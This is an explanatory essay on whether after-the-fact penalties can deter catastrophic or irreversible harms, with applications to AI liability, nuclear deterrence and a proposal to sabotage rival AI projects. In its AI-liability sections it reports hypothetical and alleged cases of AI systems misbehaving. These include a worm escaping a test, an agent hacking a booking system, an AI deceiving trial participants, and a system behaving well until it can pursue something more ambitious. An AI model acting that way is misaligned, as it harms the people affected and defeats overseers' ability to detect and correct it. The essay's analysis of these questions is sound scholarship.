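# After-the-fact sanctions and the deterrence of catastrophic or irreversible harms

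## How the threat of a later penalty changes a decision

An after-the-fact (ex post) sanction is a penalty that follows a harm, such as damages that a court awards to a victim, a fine or a prison term. Because it comes after the harm, it can prevent harm only through deterrence, which occurs when someone considering an act expects the penalty and therefore holds back or takes more care. A before-the-fact (ex ante) rule applies before any harm has happened. Examples include licences, compulsory safety tests and bonds, which are sums of money that an actor deposits in advance. Most legal systems use both kinds of measure. For example, drivers need a licence and must also pay for damage to cars they hit.

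The economic theory of deterrence began in the eighteenth century with Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and economists revived it in the 1960s. They developed it for ordinary wrongs such as theft, pollution and road accidents. It is harder to say whether the theory works for harms so large that no wrongdoer could pay for them, or so destructive that no court would be left to penalize them. The debate over liability for artificial intelligence has given this question practical importance.

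### Gain against expected penalty

The modern version comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treated an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and effort elsewhere. If Y is the offender's income from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment in money terms, the expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

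For someone who is risk-neutral, valuing a gamble at its average payoff, this simplifies to Y − pf. If g is the gain over the next best option, it follows that a rational actor refrains when the probability of punishment times the penalty, p × f, is at least g, which is Becker's condition. For example, if an act would gain someone $1 million and the chance of punishment is 20%, deterring it takes a penalty of at least $5 million.

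A person who is neutral about risk responds only to the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. An enforcer (the court, regulator, state or rival that detects a wrong and imposes the penalty) can therefore halve the chance of punishment and double its size without losing any deterrence. People who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, while people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker interpreted the crime data of the time as a sign that offenders, on balance, like risk.

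Becker noted that if deterrence were the only aim, society could make punishment almost certain and set the penalty above the offender's gain, but police, courts and prisons cost money. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, give the usual rule for a fixed chance of detection, which is to set the fine equal to the harm divided by that chance. The expected fine then equals the harm, and people go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. Becker's condition aims instead to stop the act, which takes an expected penalty as large as the gain, and the gain may be far smaller than the harm.

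### Paying for all the harm

When harm is accidental, the actor's decision is how much to spend on avoiding it. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the standard model of this decision. An actor who must pay for all the harm it causes bears the cost of its precautions and its expected damages. Society bears the same costs, so the choice that minimizes the actor's total cost also minimizes society's. The actor therefore takes every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

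Suppose a firm's product has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and a $1 million precaution would cut the chance to 5%. The firm takes the precaution because it reduces expected damages from $5 million to $2.5 million. It declines a second $1 million precaution that would cut the chance from 5% to 4%, because that would save only $500,000. On this theory, it is right to decline. In Shavell's own numerical example, too, the best level of care leaves a 10% chance of an accident, although more expensive care would reduce it to 8%. If the firm's product could cause $50 billion of harm instead, the second precaution would be worth $500 million.

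This assumes that the firm expects to pay in full. If victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, the first precaution would save the firm $750,000 in expected damages, so the firm would not spend $1 million on it. The break-even point is 40%. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) proposes raising the award to offset the chance that the firm escapes liability. At 30%, a court would have to order about $167 million for a $50 million harm.

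### Damages, fines and prison

Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, and the main economic argument for them is that a wrongdoer may escape liability.

Courts decide who owes damages under two basic rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard, "due care", that the courts set. Negligence is the dominant rule, and Shavell describes strict liability as mainly a rule for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. In the example, a court that knew the figures would call the $1 million precaution due care, since it prevents more harm than it costs. The firm's expected costs would then be:

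| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $1 million |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| Negligence | $5 million | $1 million |

Both strict liability and negligence lead the firm to take the precaution. Under strict liability, the court must know the size of the harm, while under negligence it must also know how careful the firm was and how careful it should have been. The firm bears the remaining $2.5 million of expected harm under strict liability, but under negligence the victims bear it if the firm was careful, so a careful firm has no reason to consider whether it should be running the activity on this scale at all. Shavell's point extends to any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, and the dictionary entry gives research and development as an example.

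Polinsky and Shavell recommend using fines first, and prison only once the offender's wealth runs out, because a fine only transfers money to the state while prison uses up resources. Prison remains useful against people who have little money to lose, and it keeps them from offending while they are inside.

That last effect is incapacitation, which, like physical prevention, works without changing the offender's calculations. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a reservoir, which the state can protect by fencing it in or by punishing those who pollute it. A fence works even on people who have never heard of the penalty, while a penalty leaves the act possible and relies on the polluter's judgement. The case for waiting until harm occurs often depends on who knows more about the danger. If the owner of a live wire knows how dangerous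 it is to leave it exposed and officials do not, a penalty for any injury leaves the decision to the better-informed party. Where only officials know that an insecticide is carcinogenic, the same reasoning favours acting before harm occurs.

Compensating victims is separate from deterring harm. If an insurer pays the penalty and the careless firm's premium never changes, victims are compensated but the firm isn't deterred. A fine can deter without compensating anyone. Insurance can also compensate victims more cheaply than liability can. By the estimates Shavell cites, the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. Shavell argues that if nobody needed an incentive to be careful, it would be better to drop liability and rely on insurance.

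### What a later penalty needs

For the threat to change a decision, several things have to be true at once:

1. Someone detects the wrong.
2. Someone traces it to the actor.
3. An enforcer is able to collect, which supposes that the enforcer has survived the harm and that the wrongdoer still has something to take.
4. The actor foresees this before acting.
5. The actor cares about the loss.

A penalty follows only if investigators notice a wrong, trace it to someone and win the case, so the chances of each multiply. If each chance is one half, Becker's p is 12.5%, and the penalty must be eight times the gain to offset it. Court errors weaken the threat further, because wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for offending and wrongful convictions reduce the benefit of behaving well, since the innocent may be fined too. In Polinsky and Shavell's treatment, the deterrent force of a fine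 f is p × f × (1 − a − c), where p is the chance of being caught, and a and c are the chances that a court wrongly acquits or wrongly convicts someone who has been caught. If a is 20% and c is 10%, the fine loses three tenths of its deterrent force.

The theory's assumption of foresight has been the hardest to reconcile with how real people behave. People are deterred by the penalty they perceive, whatever the true odds. In *Does Criminal Law Deter*, Robinson and Darley (2004) accept that having a system of punishment deters crime, but they conclude that adjusting its rules to increase deterrence usually does not work. Potential offenders often do not know the rules, cannot apply them in the moment, or expect to gain more than they lose because punishment is rare. The model fits a company with a legal department better than it fits someone who is drunk, and most proposals to deter large technological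 harms are aimed at companies. Some people cannot be moved by a threat at all, and Polinsky and Shavell give the insane as the standard example.

### Irreversible harm and catastrophic harm

An irreversible harm is one that nobody can undo or compensate in kind, whatever its size. A catastrophic harm is one so large that the wrongdoer cannot pay for it, or one that disables the enforcer. People often run the two together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein kept them apart: Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed one precautionary principle for each. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, regulators should pay something now to keep the option of preventing the harm later. For catastrophic ones, they should take special care against the worst case. (Sunstein's catastrophes are simply very bad outcomes, without reference to anyone's ability to pay.)

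Irreversibility is common and often trivial. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but no reason for special precautions. Deaths are irreversible too, and deterrence can still work against them, because a firm that expects to pay heavily for deaths will spend money to avoid them. The difficulty is that a court has to put a figure on something that has no market value, and too low a figure weakens the incentive. In the example above, the firm would skip its $1 million precaution if it expected a court to value the $50 million harm at less than $20 million.

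Whether a harm is catastrophic in the sense used here depends partly on who causes it. A $50 million loss is more than a start-up with $5 million in the bank can pay, but a large manufacturer could absorb it as a bad quarter. A catastrophic harm may also be reversible. If a computer worm wipes millions of machines, their owners can rebuild them, but the firm responsible may still be unable to pay even a tenth of the bill. This weakens the firm's incentive to prevent the harm, because even a perfectly accurate award can't make it expect to pay the full amount. If a harm also destroys the courts, there is no penalty at all.

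### Whom the threat could reach when an AI system causes harm

The developer is the obvious party to penalize. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe three cases in which existing American law could plausibly make a developer pay damages for carelessness. In the first, researchers who are testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads worldwide. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that the developer released without adequate safeguards.

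Tracing harm to an AI system is a weak point in all such cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Courts can sometimes find fault without technical detail. Legal scholar Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* in August 2026, points out that a court may infer fault from the mere fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. In the same article, law professor Ryan Calo doubts that American courts will apply strict liability to AI makers under current law if they see the technology as useful, which would leave victims to prove negligence.

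The user might also be held liable. Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent for a spot in a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The user gave the instruction, but one company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third hosted it, and the law has not settled how to divide liability among them.

The state could also penalise individual officers and engineers. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argue that if both an agent and the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) can pay a fine, it makes no difference which of them the state fines, because they can shift the cost between themselves by contract. If the agent cannot pay, the state should fine the principal, or the pair will escape part of the fine. The threat of prison for the agent can then add deterrence, since an employer can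 dock an employee's pay but cannot threaten imprisonment.

An AI system ordinarily owns nothing and cannot go to prison, so a fine should fall on the developer or user, who can pay it and change how the system behaves. People can threaten the system itself with shutdown, retraining or loss of access, but each threat deters only if the system foresees it and gives it weight when choosing what to do. If the system does neither, shutdown can only incapacitate it after the harm has occurred.

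## The argument that a penalty needs an enforcer who survives

The economic theory of deterrence takes it for granted that the enforcer outlives the offence. After a theft or a car crash, the police and the courts are still there. A few harms could be large enough to remove them, and for those harms there is a short argument that the threat of punishment has no effect:

1. A penalty deters only through the cost that the actor expects from it when deciding what to do.
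2. A penalty for a given harm falls only in futures in which that harm has happened.
3. If the harm is a large enough catastrophe, nobody in those futures is able to impose the penalty.
4. So the actor expects no penalty for the catastrophe, and the threat adds nothing to the expected cost of risking it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute must be about whether they are true. Premise 2 is close to a definition of an after-the-fact sanction. Premise 1 sets aside people who obey the law because it is the law, or because they think the act is wrong. They may well avoid risking a catastrophe, but not because of the penalty. The premise also concerns what the actor expects, so a threat can still deter someone who wrongly believes an enforcer will survive. The hard question is how many real catastrophes fit premise 3.

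### The argument in writing on AI liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine, that nobody could bring a lawsuit over human extinction or after a catastrophe so disruptive that the legal system had stopped working.

Weil used this argument against a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. In 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers in favour of "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It proposed that a developer should share liability "if an actual catastrophic incident occurs" and the developer's safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to it. Weil answered that nobody could impose such liability after human extinction, a danger that Anthropic's chief executive had publicly warned about.

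A court can end up unable to collect because the award bankrupts the firm or because the disaster leaves no functioning legal system. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls both kinds of risk uninsurable. Only the loss of the legal system fits the argument above, since a bankrupt firm still faces a working court that can take its remaining assets.

Some lawyers respond to the danger of extinction by looking for duties that apply before any harm occurs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have such a duty to regulate AI under international law. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when delay may have irreversible consequences. Weil would instead keep liability as the main tool but change what triggers it.

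### A model with two kinds of harm

Suppose that an activity can end in three ways. With probability h it causes a lesser harm that a court can still punish. With probability q it causes a catastrophe that leaves no enforcer. Otherwise nothing bad happens. If enforcers punish the lesser harm with probability p, and the sanction is s, the expected penalty is

h × p × s + q × 0 = h × p × s.

The probability of catastrophe, q, has dropped out.

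A hypothetical firm has a product with a 2% chance of causing a $500 million harm. Courts punish such harms half the time, and they set the sanction at $1 billion to make up for the cases that go unpunished. The firm can afford to pay it. The catastrophic case uses Weil's illustration of a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The table compares the firm's current position with two changes it could make.

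| | h | q | Firm's expected penalty | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | 0.2% | $10 million | $2.01 billion |
| Risk of catastrophe halved | 2% | 0.1% | $10 million | $1.01 billion |
| Fewer small harms, more risk of catastrophe | 1% | 0.3% | $5 million | $3.005 billion |

The firm gains nothing by lowering q. Halving the risk of catastrophe is worth $1 billion to everyone else, but the firm's expected penalty stays at $10 million, so a firm that considered only its penalties would spend nothing on it.

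It can even profit from making matters worse. By shifting risk from harms that courts can punish to a catastrophe that they can't, the firm halves its expected penalty while the expected harm to others rises by about $1 billion. (If a catastrophe would also wipe out lawsuits over earlier, smaller harms, the expected penalty is really (1 − q) × h × p × s. A higher q then lowers the bill directly, although at these odds the saving is only about $20,000.)

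Such a shift need not be deliberate. A developer could train an AI system until it stopped causing small, visible trouble, but still misbehaved when a great deal was at stake. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part, and whose owners reprogram it or shut it down once the deceit comes to light. A system that better understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance at something more ambitious. In the online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could push AI companies to eliminate warning shots, the limited incidents that might have become catastrophes, while doing little about the catastrophic risk itself. Weil doubts that this is the likely outcome, but proposes countering it with punitive damages that make s rise with q.

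The model assumes that a firm can change h and q independently, but often it can't. Better security at a data centre, for example, makes petty theft less likely and a dangerous model harder to steal. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that existential risks are uninsurable but predicts that measures against lesser catastrophes will also reduce existential risk, to the extent that the two are correlated.

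Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that liability can deter even an existential disaster. A developer about to release a system cannot know which kind of failure will follow, if any. Tan treats this as Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes. Small disasters and existential ones would both come from the same flaw, a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended, so a developer who fears a lawsuit over a small disaster has a reason to fix that flaw. On this view, liability still deters developers beforehand, even if no court would survive an existential disaster to enforce it.

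That is a good reason to expect some protection, but depending on the figures, it could be far too little. Suppose a precaution halves both h and q, saving the firm $5 million in expected penalties and everyone else just over $1 billion in expected harm. The firm will buy it at $4 million and refuse it at $6 million. It would make the same choices if the risk of catastrophe were ten times higher or zero. Fear of lesser penalties can lower q as a side effect, but the firm won't take more care when q is higher.

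### Murder

Restoring the term that the argument sets to zero helps test premise 3. Let r be the chance that some enforcer survives the catastrophe and imposes a sanction S. The expected penalty is then h × p × s + q × r × S, and the argument holds in full only when r is zero.

Murder is irreversible, but it does not reduce r to zero, because the enforcer and the victim are different parties. The police, courts and prisons are as strong the day after a murder as they were the day before.

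When the victim is also the enforcer, the argument works even for a single death. English courts once held that nobody could sue over the death of another person, though a victim who survived could claim damages. A careless railway might therefore owe less for killing a passenger than for maiming one. Parliament changed the rule in 1846 by letting the dead person's close family benefit from a claim, which in effect supplied a claimant who would survive the harm.

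### A coup that captures the courts

A successful coup leaves the judges alive but puts them under the control of the people they would have to convict. The after-the-fact sanction for treason therefore falls mainly on people whose attempts fail.

The threat of a penalty can still deter plotters, because they don't know in advance whether they will succeed and they fear being punished if they fail. Suppose a coup succeeds with probability w, success is worth G to the plotters, and failure always brings a penalty s. The threat deters them if (1 − w) × s is at least w × G. At even odds, a penalty equal to the gain is enough. If the plotters are 90% sure of success, the penalty has to be nine times the gain, and at 99% it has to be 99 times the gain. Penalties can't keep rising like that, because a state can do little worse to plotters than execute them. The threat therefore works against plots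 that are likely to fail, but not against those most likely to succeed. AI agents with a chance to act beyond anyone's reach raise the same problem.

Courts sometimes regain the power to punish coup leaders. General Kenan Evren led a coup in Turkey in 1980, and the constitution that followed shielded the coup's leaders from prosecution. Voters removed that protection in 2010, and in 2014 a court sentenced Evren to life in prison at the age of 96. So r was above zero for the Turkish generals, but a penalty that arrives after 34 years can't have done much to deter them in 1980.

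### A disaster that destroys one country's institutions

If an AI-designed attack on power and communications left one country without working courts, but the firm responsible had its offices and bank accounts in another, the second country's courts would survive as an enforcer. It is less clear whether they would act. The victims would need the right to sue there, some evidence would have to survive the disaster, and the foreign government would have to let its courts ruin a valuable company for the sake of people who could no longer put pressure on that government.

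Weil proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments, mainly so that developers cannot escape liability by moving abroad. Such treaties could also help if a catastrophe ruined a country's legal system, but they would need to let survivors sue directly in a foreign court, because the ruined system might be unable to produce a judgment to enforce. Weil suspects that such a treaty between the United States and China may not be feasible.

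Even a foreign court that might not impose a penalty gives the firm a reason to take q into account. If there is a 25% chance that the court would take $20 billion from the firm in the example, the 0.2% risk of catastrophe adds $10 million to the expected penalty, doubling it. Halving that risk now saves the firm $5 million, where before it saved nothing. This is still far below the $1 billion that the reduction is worth to others.

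If the government itself caused the disaster, the surviving institutions may side with the wrongdoer. Weil notes that sovereign immunity generally protects governments from liability, and that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones.

### Extinction

If everyone dies, r is zero for any human enforcer. The actor may refrain because they would die too, but then the disaster itself deters them, rather than a penalty.

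One recent proposal would use a future superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, as an enforcer. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that states and companies publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks a deal on superintelligence, and to take away more than the defector gained. The agreement would also include instructions for any future superintelligence on what to do about the people who broke the rules to build it. This depends on the system at least roughly sharing human values, and on its makers being unable to order it to leave them alone. The threat might worry a company that expected to build an obedient system and benefit from it, but if an AI system killed everyone, there would be nobody left to punish.

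### Nuclear deterrence and the second strike

The Cold War seems to refute this argument. Each superpower eventually had the ability to destroy the other's government, courts and cities, yet each relied on a threat to punish an attack after it had happened, and no nuclear attack came. It is hard to prove that the threats were the reason. However, the people who designed them had thought carefully about who would be left to carry them out.

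Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for the American research institute RAND, that owning nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack, contrary to common belief. A country also had to be able to strike back after being attacked, which Wohlstetter called "a capability to strike second". Matching the enemy's arsenal weapon for weapon would not guarantee this, because one old bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

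The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, attacking would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a crater, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it would be around one in a million. A few might be in the air at the time, but they would do little damage. America's bombers spent about 4% of their time flying, and some of those flights carried no bombs, though many people thought that a third of the bombers were always airborne and ready for combat.

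Wohlstetter lists six requirements for a retaliatory force, and surviving the attack is only one of them. The force has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. Once attacked, it has to survive, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, as with detection, proof and conviction in an ordinary court. A force with an 80% chance at each of the five steps after an attack would succeed only about a third of the time.

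Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an editorial on Wohlstetter's analysis, concluded that deterrence depends on what a country would have left after an attack. This is premise 3 applied to weapons design, and the United States met the requirement by building weapons that were hard to destroy. Wohlstetter had warned that no new missile would guarantee deterrence, but The Defense Post (2024) judges that the balance was less delicate than he feared. From 1960, the land-based Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missiles gave the country a force that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate.

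The nuclear case contradicts the claim that no catastrophe can be punished, but it supports the reasoning behind that claim, that a penalty needs an enforcer who survives. Strategists accepted this reasoning and spent enormous sums on forces, such as missile submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate. Courts and regulators have no comparable means of surviving a catastrophe to impose a penalty.

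### Why a survivor would bother to retaliate

A submarine crew that survives an attack still has to fire back, and killing millions of people in the attacker's cities won't bring back the dead. A government that considered only future consequences might well hold its fire, or bargain over whatever remained. If the attacker foresees this, the threat won't deter the attack, even if the weapons would survive it.

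Ordinary courts rarely face this problem. Imprisoning a burglar does not undo the burglary either, but the court expects more burglars, and letting this one go would weaken its threat against them. After a final catastrophe, there may be no future offenders to deter, and so no such reason to punish.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would badly hurt the country that makes it, so long as the other side believes that country will follow through. Besides having weapons, a government has to form the intention to retaliate, sometimes deliberately, and convince others that it has done so.

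One way to convince them is to leave oneself little choice. The United States stationed tens of thousands of troops in Western Europe who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion. Schelling remarked that they were there to die gloriously. Lecture notes titled *Credible Commitments* explain that their deaths would have forced the United States to fight even if it cared little for Europe.

Another way to make a threat credible is to threaten a risk instead of a certain outcome. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* retells Schelling's picture of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because both would burn, but each can act in ways that make an accidental fire more likely, and the other has to take that threat seriously. Similarly, a government that would never deliberately choose nuclear war can still start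 a crisis that it might lose control of.

These methods suited the Cold War because each side knew whom it was deterring and where a large attack would come from. The potential attacker also had cities, an army and a government to lose, and the other side could aim its retaliatory force at them in advance. By contrast, an AI company might cause a disaster by accident, investigators might not know whose system was responsible, and if the company perished in the disaster, there would be nothing left to take from it. A terrorist group that wants the catastrophe and expects to die in it is even less like the Soviet Union.

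### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that controlled a superintelligence might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, despite the engineering that protects them, and then nobody could punish it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states prevent this by threatening to sabotage any rival project that came close to building such a system. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the means as cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs.

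Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe nuclear deterrence as retaliation and MAIM as preemption, and they compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A rival state acts when it sees a dangerous project, while it still has the power to act. Their main example of what would provoke sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. States would begin with limited measures and escalate if the project continued.

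The trigger is therefore the conduct that might lead to the catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself, so premise 3 does not apply. MAIM also avoids the problem of pointless revenge, because sabotage immediately benefits the saboteur by setting its rival back. The saboteur does not have to reveal itself, because, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, the prospect of losing a project deters a state whether or not it could identify the culprit.

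Critics doubt that states could tell when a rival had crossed the red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to superintelligence development, lists seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and considers the red line the weakest point. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment at which a project crosses the line. A model trained to write software also gets better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. A recursion might also run too fast for anyone to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal allows. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI considers this circular because they would need the inspections to know when to carry out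 the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, pointing out that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They add that no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies.

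Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could stop an AI project, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a project, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in exercises simulating a race between the United States and China, both sides often sabotage each other and continue more slowly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND colleagues who had earlier criticised the proposal, says its basic threat is not credible.

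In an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the penalty may be too small to deter. A state that gives in to the threat is certain to lose its programme, while a state that presses on loses it only if the sabotage works and otherwise wins an enormous prize. Racing is therefore the better bet unless sabotage is certain to succeed or the target would lose more than the programme. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would probably have to extend to other targets, which would make it a threat of punishment and bring a much greater danger of war.

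Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway, because escalating pressure would make the riskiest research methods less attractive and force the state to spend resources on protection. If it continued regardless, it would have revealed its intentions. They don't believe that a state expecting such a response would press on at all costs. This is a reasonable case for slowing and steering a race, but it answers the objection only if the later stages of escalation hurt the state much more than losing the programme, and those are the stages that worry the critics. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) already list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race for AI that matches people in all areas, though they think carefully designed deterrence could still be part of the alternative. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the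 race itself for that danger.

Some critics would draw the line earlier still. MIRI suggests monitoring the manufacture of advanced chips and the concentration of computing power, which are easier to track than research progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, is closer to Wohlstetter's approach. It would leave the pace of AI progress alone and make the United States resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes. If that worked, an enforcer would survive. Neither side suggests waiting until a rival has gained decisive power and then punishing it.

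### The narrower thesis

The argument holds in a more limited form. An after-the-fact sanction adds nothing to the deterrence of a particular harm if the actor expects that, once the harm has happened, nobody will be both able and willing to impose it. This is fully true of extinction and of any disaster that destroys every legal system with power over the wrongdoer. It becomes true of a coup only as success becomes certain, because until then the plotters have to fear being punished if they fail. The argument does not count against penalties for lesser harms with the same causes, or for dangerous conduct that has not yet hurt anyone. It also does not settle whether an actor who would die in the catastrophe needs any further reason to avoid it.

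## Whether fear of the catastrophe itself is enough

A developer who would die in a catastrophe has a reason to avoid it even if no court would survive. Fear of dying does not depend on an investigation, trial or enforcer, and a larger disaster is more likely to reach whoever caused it. If this fear were strong enough, it would hardly matter that nobody could impose a penalty afterwards.

### The actor's own share of the loss

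The usual reply is that an actor weighs only its own losses. Suppose the firm from the previous section, whose product carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, is worth $20 billion and would perish too. Halving the risk is worth $20 million to the firm and $1 billion to everyone else. The firm would buy a precaution that cost $15 million but refuse one that cost $25 million. Fear of ruin gives the firm a reason to reduce the risk, but the reduction is worth only about 2% as much to the firm as to everyone else.

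In an extinction, the people who run the firm would lose their lives as well as their money. An executive might pay $10,000 to remove a 0.1% risk of their own death. To that executive, a $1 million precaution that cut the risk of extinction by the same amount would seem overpriced, but if the world's eight billion people valued it at only a dollar each, it would be worth $8 billion. Jason Matheny made the general point in 2007, in a passage quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), that extinction risks are market failures because no individual gets a noticeable benefit from paying to reduce them.

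Some people also knowingly risk death. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people have risked their lives for power, glory, military victory and scientific discovery. He expects that some developers might do the same if they thought the risk was small and the reward great.

Someone who expects to die within a few decades anyway can find even a large risk of catastrophe worth taking for a chance to live longer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the life expectancy of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises average life expectancy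 when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below one in three.

That calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the same self-interest often favours waiting, though usually for less than ten years. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a planner who acts for humankind. They find that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to prevent extinction and might give up the technology if some risk remained. So a person can take their own death fully into account and still accept a gamble that such a planner would refuse.

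### A race in which both sides share the ruin

Competition discourages restraint. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while society at large benefits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments may face a similar trade-off if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

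Tan goes further. In a model of a race between two states, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go ahead, even though each state counts its own ruin in full. The states are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

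- V is the value of the prize, if the AGI is safe.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- D is the cost of ruin to each state, if it is not.
- S is the follower's share of the prize.

The expected payoffs are then:

Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

An unsafe AGI ruins both states whoever deployed it, so the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both payoffs. It cancels when a state subtracts one payoff from the other to decide whether to lead. The difference is (1 − 2S) × π × V − I, so leading is better whenever the prize is worth more than I / ((1 − 2S) × π).

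Tan compares this preemption threshold with two others. The first is the private break-even point, past which a state does better by leading than it would if nobody deployed. The second is the point past which deployment is socially worthwhile, because the expected prize exceeds the cost of deployment plus the expected ruin of both states. The table covers the case in which the winner gets everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.

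| Threshold | Formula when S = 0 | Prize needed if D = 100 | Prize needed if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I / π | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Private break-even | (I + (1 − π) × D) / π | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Social optimum | (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Suppose the prize is worth 20 and ruin would cost each state 100. The leader can expect 16 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of ruin and 10 for deployment, a net loss of 14. The follower can expect to lose 20. Each state would therefore rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prize values where this happens, from 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region".

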